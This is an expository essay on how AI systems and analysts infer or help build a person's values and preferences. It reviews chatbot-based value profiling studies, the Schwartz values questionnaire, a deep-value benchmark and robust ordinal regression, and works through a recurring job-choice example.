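The inference takes five steps:

1. Collect transcripts of the person's conversations, ideally on many subjects.
2. Have a language model list the topics, the person's attitude to each, and the messages that support this reading. For the woman, one entry might be "mother's operation", with the message in which she cancelled a holiday to be there.
3. Map these entries to a fixed list of values. The cancelled holiday might count as evidence that she values caring for people close to her.
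4. Use the result to predict how she would answer questions she has not discussed.
5. Compare the predictions with a baseline, such as her own answers to a questionnaire.

The third step is hard because people disagree about which value a sentence expresses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written about how an AI should behave. One researcher labelled every answer with values from an adapted list, and a second independently labelled a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with a human coder slightly more, at 0.55, although the first researcher had seen the model's labels before finishing the coding. If two careful readers agree only moderately, there is often no clear right answer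 for a model to find.

The same label can also cover different wishes. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people meant citing sources, others following experts, and others including unpopular views. An assistant that recorded only "truthfulness" could not determine which of these a person wanted.

Chopra's master's thesis, *Uncovering Value Dynamics in Conversations Using Computational Methods* (2025), uses a simpler method that does not rely on a language model's judgement. Chopra wrote example sentences for each value and assigned each spoken sentence to the value whose examples it most resembled. Chopra calls a mismatch between the priorities people report and the values they express in conversation a "value expression gap". When a system's predictions differ from someone's questionnaire answers, the cause could be such a gap or a mistake by the system.

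### The Schwartz values and the PVQ-RR

Many researchers take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The current version has 19 values, some of which are varieties of a broader one:

| Values | What someone who scores high considers important |
|---|---|
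| Self-direction (thought, action) | Forming her own opinions; making her own decisions |
| Stimulation | Excitement and new experiences |
| Hedonism | Enjoying life |
| Achievement | Ambition and success |
| Power (dominance, resources) | Telling others what to do; being wealthy |
| Face | Protecting her public image |
| Security (personal, societal) | Her own safety; a stable country |
| Tradition | The customs of her family, culture or religion |
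| Conformity (rules, interpersonal) | Obeying rules; not upsetting people |
| Humility | Being modest and satisfied with what she has |
| Benevolence (care, dependability) | Helping people close to her; being reliable |
| Universalism (concern, nature, tolerance) | Justice for everyone; the environment; accepting people who differ from her |

The usual questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. One is "It is important to her to make her own decisions about her life." Respondents rate how much each description resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

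Some people give high scores to almost everything, so researchers subtract each person's average over all 57 items from their score for each value. Suppose the woman answers 6, 6 and 5 to the items on caring for people close to her, for an average of 5.67. If her overall average is 4.2, her centred score is +1.47, and care is one of her strongest values. If her overall average is 5.5, the same three answers give only +0.17. The centred scores therefore describe the relative importance of her values, which is what matters when they conflict.

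They still do not determine her preference about the job, because no item measures how much closeness to her family she would give up for success at work.

### Twenty people and a chatbot called Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) carried out all five steps with 20 people and then asked them what they thought of the results. The researchers recruited the participants through personal and professional contacts. They were 20 to 29 years old, with an average age of 23, and came from 15 cultural backgrounds. Each filled in the PVQ-RR and chatted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and posed as a human friend. The study required at least eight five-minute sessions, but participants on average sent 159 messages over 24 days and talked for more than three hours.

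Day's main instructions were to be curious and bring up new topics, with no mention of values. But before each session another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the conversation some direction by reading the person's earlier messages and writing a strategy for Day. One version of Gemini's instructions included considering the person's core motivations, fears and values.

In a two-hour interview, the researchers then used three probes, which are exercises designed to draw out reactions to something the AI had produced.

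#### A map of what they talked about

The first probe was an interactive map of the topics in each person's chats, about 110 per person. The software sorted topics into six areas of life, such as work and leisure, and rated the person's attitude to each from −7 to +7. Participants could click on a topic to read the messages behind it and the model's reasoning.

Participants gave an average of 3.95 out of 5 to the statement that the map accurately represented their values. Several noticed connections between parts of their lives that they had missed while chatting. Others pointed out that the map depended on what they had happened to discuss. One said that if she kept talking about her job, Day's impression of her would be limited to her job, and another compared herself to the moon because people see only one side of it.

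#### Four imitations

In the second probe, an AI answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two were the same for everyone, on the responsibilities of the wealthy and on community versus individual freedom. The participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask to decide whether someone could be a friend. Each question had four answers from different personas, and participants rated them from 1 to 6 for how much they were "like me", without knowing which was which. Yun and colleagues converted the averages to percentages, so that a rating of 1 becomes 0% and a rating of 6 becomes 100%:

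| What the AI had to work from | Wealth | Community | Own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| The person's 19 questionnaire scores | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random scores | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's views | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

These percentages express average ratings, not rates of correct answers. The 77% corresponds to about 4.8 out of 6, where 5 means "like me". The random persona's 51% is a useful comparison because that persona used no information about the person. Some participants gave it middling ratings because its answers were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

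The chats clearly gave the AI information about the participants, but they had only a small advantage over the questionnaire. The difference between 77% and 73% is about 0.2 points on the six-point scale, which is weak evidence with only 20 people. The rating also deliberately covered both what an answer said and how it said it. The persona built from chats could copy the participant's phrasing and mention details such as a fear of heights, while the one built from 19 numbers could not. The chat persona's advantage may therefore come from sounding more like the person rather than knowing their values better.

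#### Predicting the questionnaire

For the third probe, Gemini 2.5 Pro read each person's conversation history and answered all 57 items on their behalf, giving a confidence level and supporting evidence for each. On average, 30.1% of its answers matched the person's own exactly and 63.6% were within one point. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Yun and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement.

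How good is 63.6%? If both sets of answers were random and evenly spread from 1 to 6, 44% would be within one point of each other. But real answers are not evenly spread. If nearly everyone says that independent thought matters to them, a model can score well by predicting the same for each person. Weighted kappa, which Yun and colleagues also report, allows for this by correcting for chance agreement, and it penalises large misses more than small ones:

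| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Face | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction of thought, three quarters of the predictions were close, but they barely distinguished participants who valued it more from those who valued it less. Humility had fewer close predictions but the highest kappa. The median kappa over the 19 values was 0.26, so the 63.6% overstates how well the model distinguished one participant from another.

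The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think this leaning towards openness and autonomy probably came from its training data. The conversations could also have contributed, since only 6% of the topics concerned culture, and young people chatting with a new friend may have little reason to mention family customs.

#### Choosing between two portraits

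Finally, participants saw two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire answers and one from the model's, without being told which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said the chart from their own answers represented them better. If everyone had picked at random, 15 or more would have chosen that chart only about one time in 50. Some may have recognised the answers they had given, but several said that Day had seen only part of who they were.

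Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one realised that she had misread questions which the model had understood. Another said that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would give stronger answers next time. A third thought the model did best on the items he had found most ambiguous.

### The questionnaire as a baseline

These reasons raise a problem for the whole comparison, because the PVQ-RR is itself a form of elicitation, with its own wording and biases. One participant hesitated over the item about wanting her country to be "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Another thought that people answer surveys in a way that makes them feel better about themselves. So when the model and the questionnaire disagree, the comparison alone cannot show which is closer to the person's values.

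One can at least check whether people answer the three items for a value consistently. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The participants' own answers had a median alpha of 0.72, but only 0.18 for self-direction of thought. The model's near-zero kappa for that value may therefore reflect inconsistency in the participants' answers as much as poor prediction.

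The model's answers had a slightly higher median alpha, 0.78. This consistency doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because a model that misreads someone can misread them the same way on all three items. On wealth, however, the model's alpha was −0.12. It treated wanting the power that money brings, wanting to be rich and wanting to show off as separate matters, while the participants' answers to these items mostly rose and fell together.

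Having participants retake the questionnaire would make the comparison more informative. If 80% of their answers a month later were within one point of their first ones, nobody could reasonably expect a model to do much better. The sample would also need to be larger and more varied. Twenty people in their early twenties, many of them changing countries or starting careers, may have less settled values than older adults and may talk to chatbots more freely.

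### Deep values and surface preferences

A system may describe someone's past statements correctly but still generalize incorrectly to a new case. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has understood the patient's reason for choosing them will look for any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend only family doctors.

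To test which lesson language models draw, Ashkinaze and colleagues created the coincidence on purpose and then removed it. Each test has two parts:

- In the examples, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. One avoids harming people and adapts to the user, and the other corrects its past errors and always behaves the same way. The user always picks the first.
- In the test question, the features have swapped partners. One tool avoids harm but never adapts, and the other corrects its errors and does adapt. The model predicts which the user will pick.

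The model has generalised the deep value if it picks the tool that avoids harm, and the surface preference if it picks the tool that adapts. The deep values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five of Schwartz's values. The surface preferences were contrasts such as formal or informal address, which human raters had judged shallow and about equally attractive.

Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, the models followed the deep value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model was below 50%. The rate was about 30% whether a model saw 5, 20 or 40 examples. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. When models were told to reason step by step, the rate fell to 25%, and they often focused on the surface features in their reasoning. Telling models to generalise the deep value raised the rate to only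 33%. Tradition was the exception among the values, at 51%.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, and the user might really care about adaptable software, so the 30% should not be read as an error rate. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that only an assumption about people can settle which explanation is right, and the benchmark measures which assumption a model makes. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and that real choices rarely fit both explanations so perfectly. They also checked their material with people, who correctly predicted the user's choice in 91% of trials. But those people already knew which value the user preferred, so the result does not show what they would have inferred from the choices alone.

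The result with explicit instructions is stronger evidence of a failure, because the instructions removed the ambiguity about what to generalise. Models did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so the difficulty seems to be identifying the value behind a series of choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

An assistant could easily face this problem with the woman. Suppose she has turned down three jobs, all far from her family and all at large companies. If the assistant concludes that she dislikes large companies, it may steer her away from one that would let her work from home, near her family. In a conversation, unlike in the benchmark, the assistant can look for what she said when she turned the jobs down, or ask her.

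### How the inference goes wrong

#### Topics that never came up

The model in Yun and colleagues' study had to score every item, even if the person had never mentioned the subject. One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2, on the grounds that he did not really think about it. Its only evidence was that he and Day had never discussed it. This is weak evidence at best, because people seldom tell a friend that they want their country to stay stable.

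A model under pressure to find evidence can also give trivial remarks too much weight. Another participant rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, and the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. A system could avoid many such errors if it could report that it had no evidence, just as a careful survey lets people say they have no opinion.

#### Gaps filled with assumptions

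When a transcript contains little evidence about a value, a language model relies on generalizations about people, or about people who write in a certain way. One participant noticed that on subjects he had never discussed, the model ranked technology and mathematics above everything else.

When an assistant knows nothing about someone's attitude to tradition, the average for similar people is a sensible first guess. But the profile may present that guess as if it were a conclusion from evidence. The woman might come from a family in which several generations share a house, and an assistant that assumes young professionals care most about independence would then start with a wrong guess about her.

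Some inferences were accurate. One participant had never discussed national security directly, but the model inferred a score of 5 out of 6 from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He had given himself the same score, and the model's reasoning impressed him. However, one match could be luck, and only the match rate over many items can show whether inferring values from such associations works.

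#### Tone mistaken for position

People exaggerate, tease and make fun of themselves, particularly with friends. One participant described her shyness by saying that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model scored avoiding shame as 6, extremely important to her, with 95% confidence. She scored it 3, because she does not much care what other people think of her. The model had treated her feeling about herself as a concern for her public image.

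Another participant enjoyed "psychoanalysing" Day to get a reaction. The model inferred that he wanted power over others and scored him 5 out of 6 on that value, while he had scored himself 2. He accepted that the explanation sounded like him, but said he was only curious. In both cases the model correctly identified a feature of how the person talked but inferred too much from it.

#### Whose values are in the transcript?

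In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) found values more often on the AI's side of a conversation than on the user's. They used language models to study 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025, all on subjects that called for interpretation and not just facts. They found no values on Claude's side in 1.4% of the conversations and none on the user's side in 54.9%.

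Much of this gap comes from the counting method. The count for Claude included any consideration that seemed to guide a reply, whether or not Claude stated it, while the count for users included only values they stated explicitly, to protect their privacy. Even so, the figures suggest that a system that relies on explicit statements will often find no values from the user and many from the AI.

Huang and colleagues found that Claude often mirrors the positive values that users express, for instance by responding to "authenticity" with "authenticity". It strongly resisted users' values in only 3% of conversations. The study measured which values tend to occur together but not who raised them first, so users may sometimes have been echoing Claude.

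Suppose the woman tells her assistant she does not want to become someone she wouldn't recognise. The assistant replies that being true to herself clearly matters to her, and she writes, "I suppose so." A model that later reads the transcript could find three signs that she values authenticity. Only the first came from her unprompted, and it was vague. She might have meant she was afraid of losing touch with her family.

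Day also made remarks like this, telling one participant that they had spent their whole life as everyone's emotional support and had probably never learned to celebrate their own successes. If the participant agrees, it is hard to know whether Day noticed something true or offered an appealing description.

Labelling each message with its author is an obvious precaution, and Huang and colleagues extracted the user's values and the AI's values separately. But this does not remove the influence of one on the other. A stricter system would give most weight to values that the user brought up before the AI did, and little to simple agreement. It would still need to read the AI's messages, because a reply like "yes, definitely" can't be interpreted without the question before it.

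### Accuracy and the feeling of being understood

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as evidence about the participants' experience, not about whether the AI was right. The participant whom the model had described as caring little about his country's security had given the opposite answer himself, but when he read the model's explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Looking back on the study in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that some people found the reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. A person's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy if they have just read a fluent argument for it.

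The feeling of being understood can still be worth measuring, since it affects whether people will let an assistant act for them. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure it. They began with 1,429 items from earlier studies, narrowed them down with experts and about 600 users, and confirmed the questionnaire's structure with 259 more people. Of the 13 items in the final version, eight measure value understanding, such as whether the system "knows why I prefer a certain action", and five measure value manifestation, or whether its actions and their results fit what the user wanted.

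To test the scale, participants read about an AI travel agent that planned a budget trip to London. In one version the agent chose London, England, and in the other it chose London, Ontario, and ignored the request to keep costs down. The mistakes lowered the average manifestation score by 0.96 standard deviations but the understanding score by only 0.45. A video of a self-driving car making a risky turn, compared with a careful one, produced a similar pattern, with differences of 0.81 for manifestation and 0.24 for understanding. So people's sense that a system understands them may decline only modestly when it does the wrong thing.

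The split into two groups may also come from how the items are worded. All five manifestation items describe something going wrong, such as "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action", while none of the understanding items does. People often respond differently to negative and positive wording, whatever the subject. The researchers dropped a positively worded manifestation item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, because it fitted poorly with the others. Including both kinds of wording in each group would show how much of the split comes from wording.

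A more basic limit, which Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scale measures how well aligned a system seems to the user. Training a system to raise its scores could therefore make it seem more understanding without making it understand the user better. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression. Their participants watched or read about an AI instead of using one, so the study could not compare participants' ratings with how well a system had inferred their values.

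An assistant could make that comparison with the woman. Before she sees any profile or explanation, it could record how it expects her to answer several questions she has never discussed with it, and then ask her. It should also record its guesses for a typical person of her age and occupation. If its predictions for her are no more accurate than those guesses, it has learned little about her in particular, even if she feels it understands her well.

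## Building a preference model through rounds of comparison

An assistant that predicts the woman's answers and then checks them assumes that she already has answers. In multiple criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research that has developed over about fifty years, an analyst helps someone choose between options that differ in several respects, such as pay and distance from family. The analyst instead assumes that the person has not yet decided how to weigh these against one another, and asks questions that help them decide.

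### A different aim from machine learning

In *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) compare this tradition with machine learning. A machine learning researcher usually assumes that a fixed but unknown process generated the data, trains a model on part of the data, and tests how accurately it predicts the rest. The model succeeds if it is accurate on average across a population. In decision aiding, the model serves one person or a small group, who may make only a few comparisons before they tire. It succeeds if they accept its recommendation after seeing how it follows from what they said. They also learn what their own statements imply as they go through this process.

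The two aims suit different jobs. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (Liu, Kadziński and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank that uses transaction records to decide who gets a loan. Nobody revises the model as it runs, so the bank may accept one that is too complicated to read. Someone working out their own preferences needs a simpler model so they can see why it recommends what it does.

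The approach draws heavily on the work of the French researcher Bernard Roy. *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning* (Słowiński, 2023) reports Roy's view that the values people bring to a decision are usually "fuzzy, incomplete and influenceable". A related school, multiple criteria decision making, instead assumes an ideally rational person and looks for the objectively best option. Both schools can use the same formulas, so the formula alone does not show whether an analyst is measuring a preference or helping to build one.

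### Keeping every scale that fits

Before asking a person any questions, an analyst can rank one option above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Researchers call this dominance, and hard choices contain few such pairs. The analyst could ask her directly how much weight she gives each factor, for example how much extra pay would make up for seeing her family half as often. People find such questions difficult, and a simple weighted sum also assumes that she would trade family time for pay at the same rate whether she earns a little or a lot.

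Many analysts therefore ask people to compare whole options and then work backwards to the weights. UTA, a method Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982, looks for a value function that reproduces the comparisons. In UTA, this function represents a person's preferences by adding up a separate score for each criterion. But many value functions usually fit the same few comparisons. In an example from Słowiński, two functions fit everything a person has said about the digital economies of some countries but rank the full list very differently. The recommendation then depends on which function the software happens to pick.

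Robust ordinal regression, which Salvatore Greco and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids this by keeping every value function that fits. A preference for one option over another is necessary if the first scores at least as high under all of these functions, and possible if it does so under at least one. The method works in rounds:

1. The person compares a few options that they know well.
2. The software finds all the value functions that reproduce the comparisons.
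3. The analyst shows the person which preferences are necessary and which are only possible, along with the best and worst rank each option could have.
4. The person adds, changes or withdraws a statement, and the next round begins.

The rounds end when the person finds the recommendation convincing. Before any comparisons, the only necessary preferences are those that follow from dominance. Each new statement that fits the earlier ones can rule out some functions, so the list of necessary preferences grows or stays the same. A range of weights could represent incomplete preferences, as described earlier, but here it may only reflect what the person has not yet said.

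### A worked example

Suppose the woman now has four options, scored from 0 to 1 on pay and on closeness to her family:

| Option | Pay | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A: take the job in the other city | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: take a promotion at a branch an hour away | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C: stay in her present job | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| D: take the new job part-time and travel home often | 0.6 | 0.4 |

No option dominates another. Let *w* now be the weight on pay and 1 − *w* the weight on closeness. The total scores are

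- A: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*
- B: 0.5*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6 − 0.1*w*
- C: 0.3*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.6*w*
- D: 0.6*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.2*w*.

She says that she prefers B to A. For the model to agree, 0.6 − 0.1*w* must be at least 0.2 + 0.7*w*, so *w* can be at most 0.5. The assistant then checks the other pairs:

| Preference | Weights on pay at which it holds | After "B over A" |
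|---|---|---|
| C over A | Up to 0.54 | Necessary |
| C over B | Up to 0.60 | Necessary |
| C over D | Up to 0.625 | Necessary |
| B over D | Up to 0.67 | Necessary |
| D over A | Up to 0.40 | Possible |
| A over D | 0.40 and above | Possible |

C ranks first and B second at every allowed weight, while A and D could each be third or fourth. Under this model, her one comparison is enough to put C first, even though she has not said anything about C.

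An analyst could also rank A and D by sampling the allowed weights and counting how often each option wins. If every weight from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely, D beats A 80% of the time. But the 80% depends on the analyst's assumption that the weights are equally likely, and nothing she has said supports it.

### When the next answer does not fit

The assistant shows her that C comes first. She thinks about it and says she would rather have B than C. This requires 0.6 − 0.1*w* to be at least 0.9 − 0.6*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.6. No weight can be both at most 0.5 and at least 0.6.

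The conflict is easy to find when there are only two statements, but an analyst needs software when there are many statements and criteria. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Kadziński, Badura and Figueira, 2019) describes a method that repeatedly combines the upper and lower limits on the weights and records where each limit came from. When two limits contradict each other, the software can trace them back to the statements that produced them. It can also find the smallest set of statements that supports a given conclusion, which lets a person see why the model ranks one option above another.

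#### Withdrawing a statement

She could decide that one of her answers was a mistake, but the model's recommendation depends on which one she withdraws. If she withdraws "B over C", then *w* is at most 0.5 and C comes first, so the model recommends that she stay. If she withdraws "B over A", then *w* is at least 0.6 and A comes first, so it recommends that she move. Neither correction puts B first, although she chose B both times.

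#### Treating an answer as noise

The assistant could also keep both statements and accept some error. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a version of this that uses the value functions that come closest to reproducing everything the person said. Here, a *w* of about 0.54 minimizes the largest error. At that weight, A and C both score about 0.58 and B scores 0.55, so the closest fit to her two statements ranks B below both options she rejected.

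A statistical model can treat each answer as probably right, so a conflicting answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses this approach over several short sessions, in which people sort options into levels and place blank cards between the levels to show how far apart they are. Earlier versions of the card method treated each of these judgments as a hard constraint.

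This is sensible if she misspoke. Otherwise more data will not help, because either A or C scores higher than B at every value of *w*. A model that uses a weighted sum of only these two criteria can therefore never rank B first, no matter how often she repeats both answers.

#### Changing the model

Kadziński and colleagues point out that a conflict can come from the model's assumptions as well as from the person. The woman may have a reason for choosing B other than pay or closeness. Suppose she realises, on seeing C at the top, that she would enjoy the work at the branch much more. On this criterion B scores 0.9, A scores 0.5 and C scores 0.3. With weights of 0.3 on pay, 0.4 on closeness and 0.3 on the work, B scores 0.66, C 0.54 and A 0.50, which fits both of her statements.

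The assistant can always find some criterion that favours B, whatever her reason for choosing it, so it should ask her why she prefers B instead of searching for one that makes the numbers fit. If she says she would enjoy the work, her later comparisons should reflect that too.

The conflict could also come from the weighted sum, which assumes that each increase in pay or closeness is worth as much as the last. She may want enough money to live comfortably and enough closeness to see her mother every week, and care much less about more of either. B could then beat both A and C without a new criterion. The general form of robust ordinal regression allows for this, because it assumes only that more pay or more closeness never makes an option worse.

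Because the general form is more flexible, "B over A" would not establish any other preference among the four options, whereas the weighted sum produced four more. Those four followed from her statement and the straight-line formula together, but she had agreed only to the statement.

### Building values for environmental decisions

In robust ordinal regression, people compare whole options, partly because people tend to be more confident making decisions than explaining them. Gregory and colleagues preferred to ask about each part of an option separately. They cited evidence that people judging something complicated often simplify it without noticing, and consider fewer features than they say they do. So a person can be confident in a comparison without having considered everything that matters to them.

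Their proposal was a response to contingent valuation, in which a survey asks people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner lake. In one study, Toronto residents offered almost as much to maintain fishing in a small area of Ontario as in the whole province. In another, 35% of respondents refused to name a sum for cleaner air or said zero, even though they rated the improvement highly on other scales.

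For pollution in Lake Michigan, Gregory and colleagues suggest four steps:

1. Experts describe the lake before and after the damage. The analyst then meets three to ten groups of affected people, each with three to seven members, and asks which effects matter to them. Scenic beauty might be one, with the number of dead fish per acre of beach as a measure.
2. The groups score the possible levels of each effect from 0 to 100 and say how much each effect matters compared with the others. The analyst checks their answers for consistency. If one change is twice as important as a second, and the second is four times as important as a third, then the first should be eight times as important as the third.
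3. The analyst adds up the scores and converts the total into dollars, using an effect whose monetary value is known, such as the loss of a ton of fish to a fishery. Using several such effects is safer than relying on one.
4. The analyst changes the scores and weights to see how much the total depends on them.

#### Guidelines for sound construction

Gregory and colleagues also set out five criteria, which show what a "building code" like the one Payne and colleagues later proposed can require:

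- **Include every kind of value that matters.** The analyst should find out what people care about before writing the questions.
- **Make refusals rare.** People may refuse to say what they would pay to repair damage that someone else caused, but agree to say how much the damage matters.
- **Leave out what is irrelevant to the decision.** An analyst who lists the sources of value separately can remove one without starting again.
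- **Separate facts from values.** Experts can estimate how many fish will die, and residents can say how much that matters to them.
- **Ask the question that the decision depends on.** If a company must pay for the damage, a resident's own income should not limit the answer.

An assistant could apply the same rules to the job offer. It can look up rents and train times, but it should ask her how much a shorter journey matters. It should also ask what she cares about before limiting the criteria to pay and closeness. Asking this first would have brought up the work at the branch much earlier.

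Gregory and colleagues did not test their method on a real environmental valuation, and knew of no one who had. They acknowledge that every elicitation method affects the values it elicits, and argue that theirs at least leaves a full record for others to examine. The fourth step deserves such examination because, if the groups arrive at different totals, the analyst may return to each one and ask whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer. The groups may then agree because their first answers were only rough, or because the analyst has made agreement the goal, and a record of the changed numbers might not show which.

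### When the options have to be built too

A person cannot compare every option when there are too many to list. Someone planning a trip to Italy has to choose the cities, their order, the transport and the activities, and even a short trip allows a huge number of combinations. The computer scientists Paolo Dragone, Stefano Teso and Andrea Passerini describe methods for such problems in *Constructive Preference Elicitation* (2018).

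"Constructive" here mainly refers to how the option is built. The software assembles a travel plan from its parts, within limits such as the budget, and improves the plan as it learns the traveller's preferences. The traveller can pick the best of a few plans, improve a plan slightly, or explain what is good or bad about it. The mathematics still assumes that the traveller has a true, hidden utility function, so in this respect the methods belong to the measured view.

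These methods can handle occasional inconsistent answers. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (2017) explains that some older methods keep only the utility functions that fit every answer, so a single contradiction can leave none. Bayesian methods avoid this, but choosing the most informative question takes too much computation when there are many possible plans. A simpler learner keeps one set of weights and adjusts it after each answer.

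Suppose the learner starts on the woman's four options with weights of 0.5 for pay and 0.5 for closeness. It recommends C, which scores 0.60, and she replaces it with B. B scores 0.2 higher than C on pay and 0.3 lower on closeness, so the learner raises the weight on pay to 0.7 and lowers the weight on closeness to 0.2. It then recommends A, which she also replaces with B. The weights become 0.3 and 0.6, and the learner recommends C again. It will never recommend B, because no pair of weights ranks B first.

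Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016) offer a solution in *Coactive Critiquing*. Their learner sometimes asks people why they prefer their own version, and adds the reason to the model as a new feature. If the woman says that she would enjoy the work at the branch, the learner can then give that enjoyment some weight. Teso and colleagues expect people to refine their criteria as they explore the options, which brings the method closer to the constructed view. They also prove a limit on the learner's average regret, which is how far its recommendations fall short of the best available option. But regret is measured with a utility function, so the proof does not show how well the method serves someone who does not have one yet.

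Later, *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood* (2025) replaced the simple adjustment with weights fitted under the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. This accounts better for random errors, but it doesn't add criteria that the model leaves out.

### Is acceptance a good test?

In decision aiding, the rounds end when the person accepts the recommendation or decides to change the problem. One objection to this stopping rule is that people accept what they are shown. Most annotators in Wu's experiment did not object when a page showed them the reply they had rejected, and some participants in Yun and colleagues' study changed their view of themselves after reading a model's reasoning.

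In the worked example, the assistant asked about A and B first, and the answer put C at the top. If it had asked about B and C first, "B over C" would have put A at the top. A woman who accepted the first recommendation she saw would stay in her present job or move to the other city depending on which question came first, even though she would answer each question the same way in either order. In both cases, the assistant could correctly tell her that the recommendation followed from what she had said.

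A defender of the method can reply that she did not accept C. She saw what her first answer implied, disagreed, and gave a reason that was missing from the model. Acceptance means more when a person has seen the consequences and has an easy way to object. But the criticism is about people who do not object, and this defence does not work for them.

The second part of *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* concedes that satisfaction is hard to measure, and argues that experiments comparing the methods would be ill-founded because nobody can measure how much a person has learned. It advises checking whether the recommendation changes when the model's parameters vary within their remaining uncertainty. This check is useful, but it tests the model rather than the person. C would have passed it easily, since it came first at every weight her first answer allowed, but she still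 rejected it.

Researchers also test some interactive methods on an artificial decision maker with a known utility function. Such a test can show that the software finds good options for someone with a fixed utility function, but not that it helps someone without one.

Other tests are still possible. An assistant could start again a week later with a different pair of options and see whether the woman makes the same choice. If she does, she may have remembered it, but if she does not, the order of the questions probably played a part. The assistant could also leave a few comparisons out when building the model, then check whether the finished model predicts them. In an experiment, researchers could give some people a recommendation that does not follow from their answers, with an equally fluent explanation, and tell them afterwards. If people accepted these recommendations about as often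 as the real ones, their acceptance would be very weak evidence that a recommendation fits their preferences.

Another approach is to check for a known distortion. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a first attempt to apply the building code, with two managers of oyster habitats. They learned a more deliberate way of stating their preferences, practised it on a familiar decision, and then used it on the problem they cared about. The training aimed to reduce the prominence effect, in which people making a choice give extra weight to whatever seems most important, as in the road safety study. The managers' final weights appeared free of it. Two people are far too few to show that the training works, but a larger study could check for the same distortion without relying on whether people were happy with the result.

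## Helping people form preferences in conversation with a language model

Robust ordinal regression works only with criteria that someone has already put into its model. The woman with the job offer mentioned how much she would enjoy the work at the branch only because a ranking based on pay and closeness looked wrong to her. A language model could have asked about the work at the start. It can also ask open questions, interpret her answers, and invent examples to suit her, such as a version of the new job with three days a week at home.

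But if the model supplies the considerations, the examples and some of the words, it becomes harder to know where her preference came from. She may have recognised something that already mattered to her, or accepted a suggestion because it sounded reasonable, and she might describe both in the same way.

### Asking informative questions

Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may want news of tournaments or advice on their serve. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model ask. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model reads the conversation so far and writes the question it expects to be most informative. They tried three kinds of question, which would look like this for the job offer:

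| Kind of question | Example | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Would you take the job if you could work from home three days a week? | A judgement on a specific case |
| Yes or no | Would you move for a job you enjoyed less? | A general rule |
| Open-ended | What would you miss most if you moved? | Reasons in the person's own words |

Li and colleagues tested the method on 388 people in three areas: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 questioned some of them for five minutes. Others spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelling existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had told it. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said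 yes and 0.2 when they said no.

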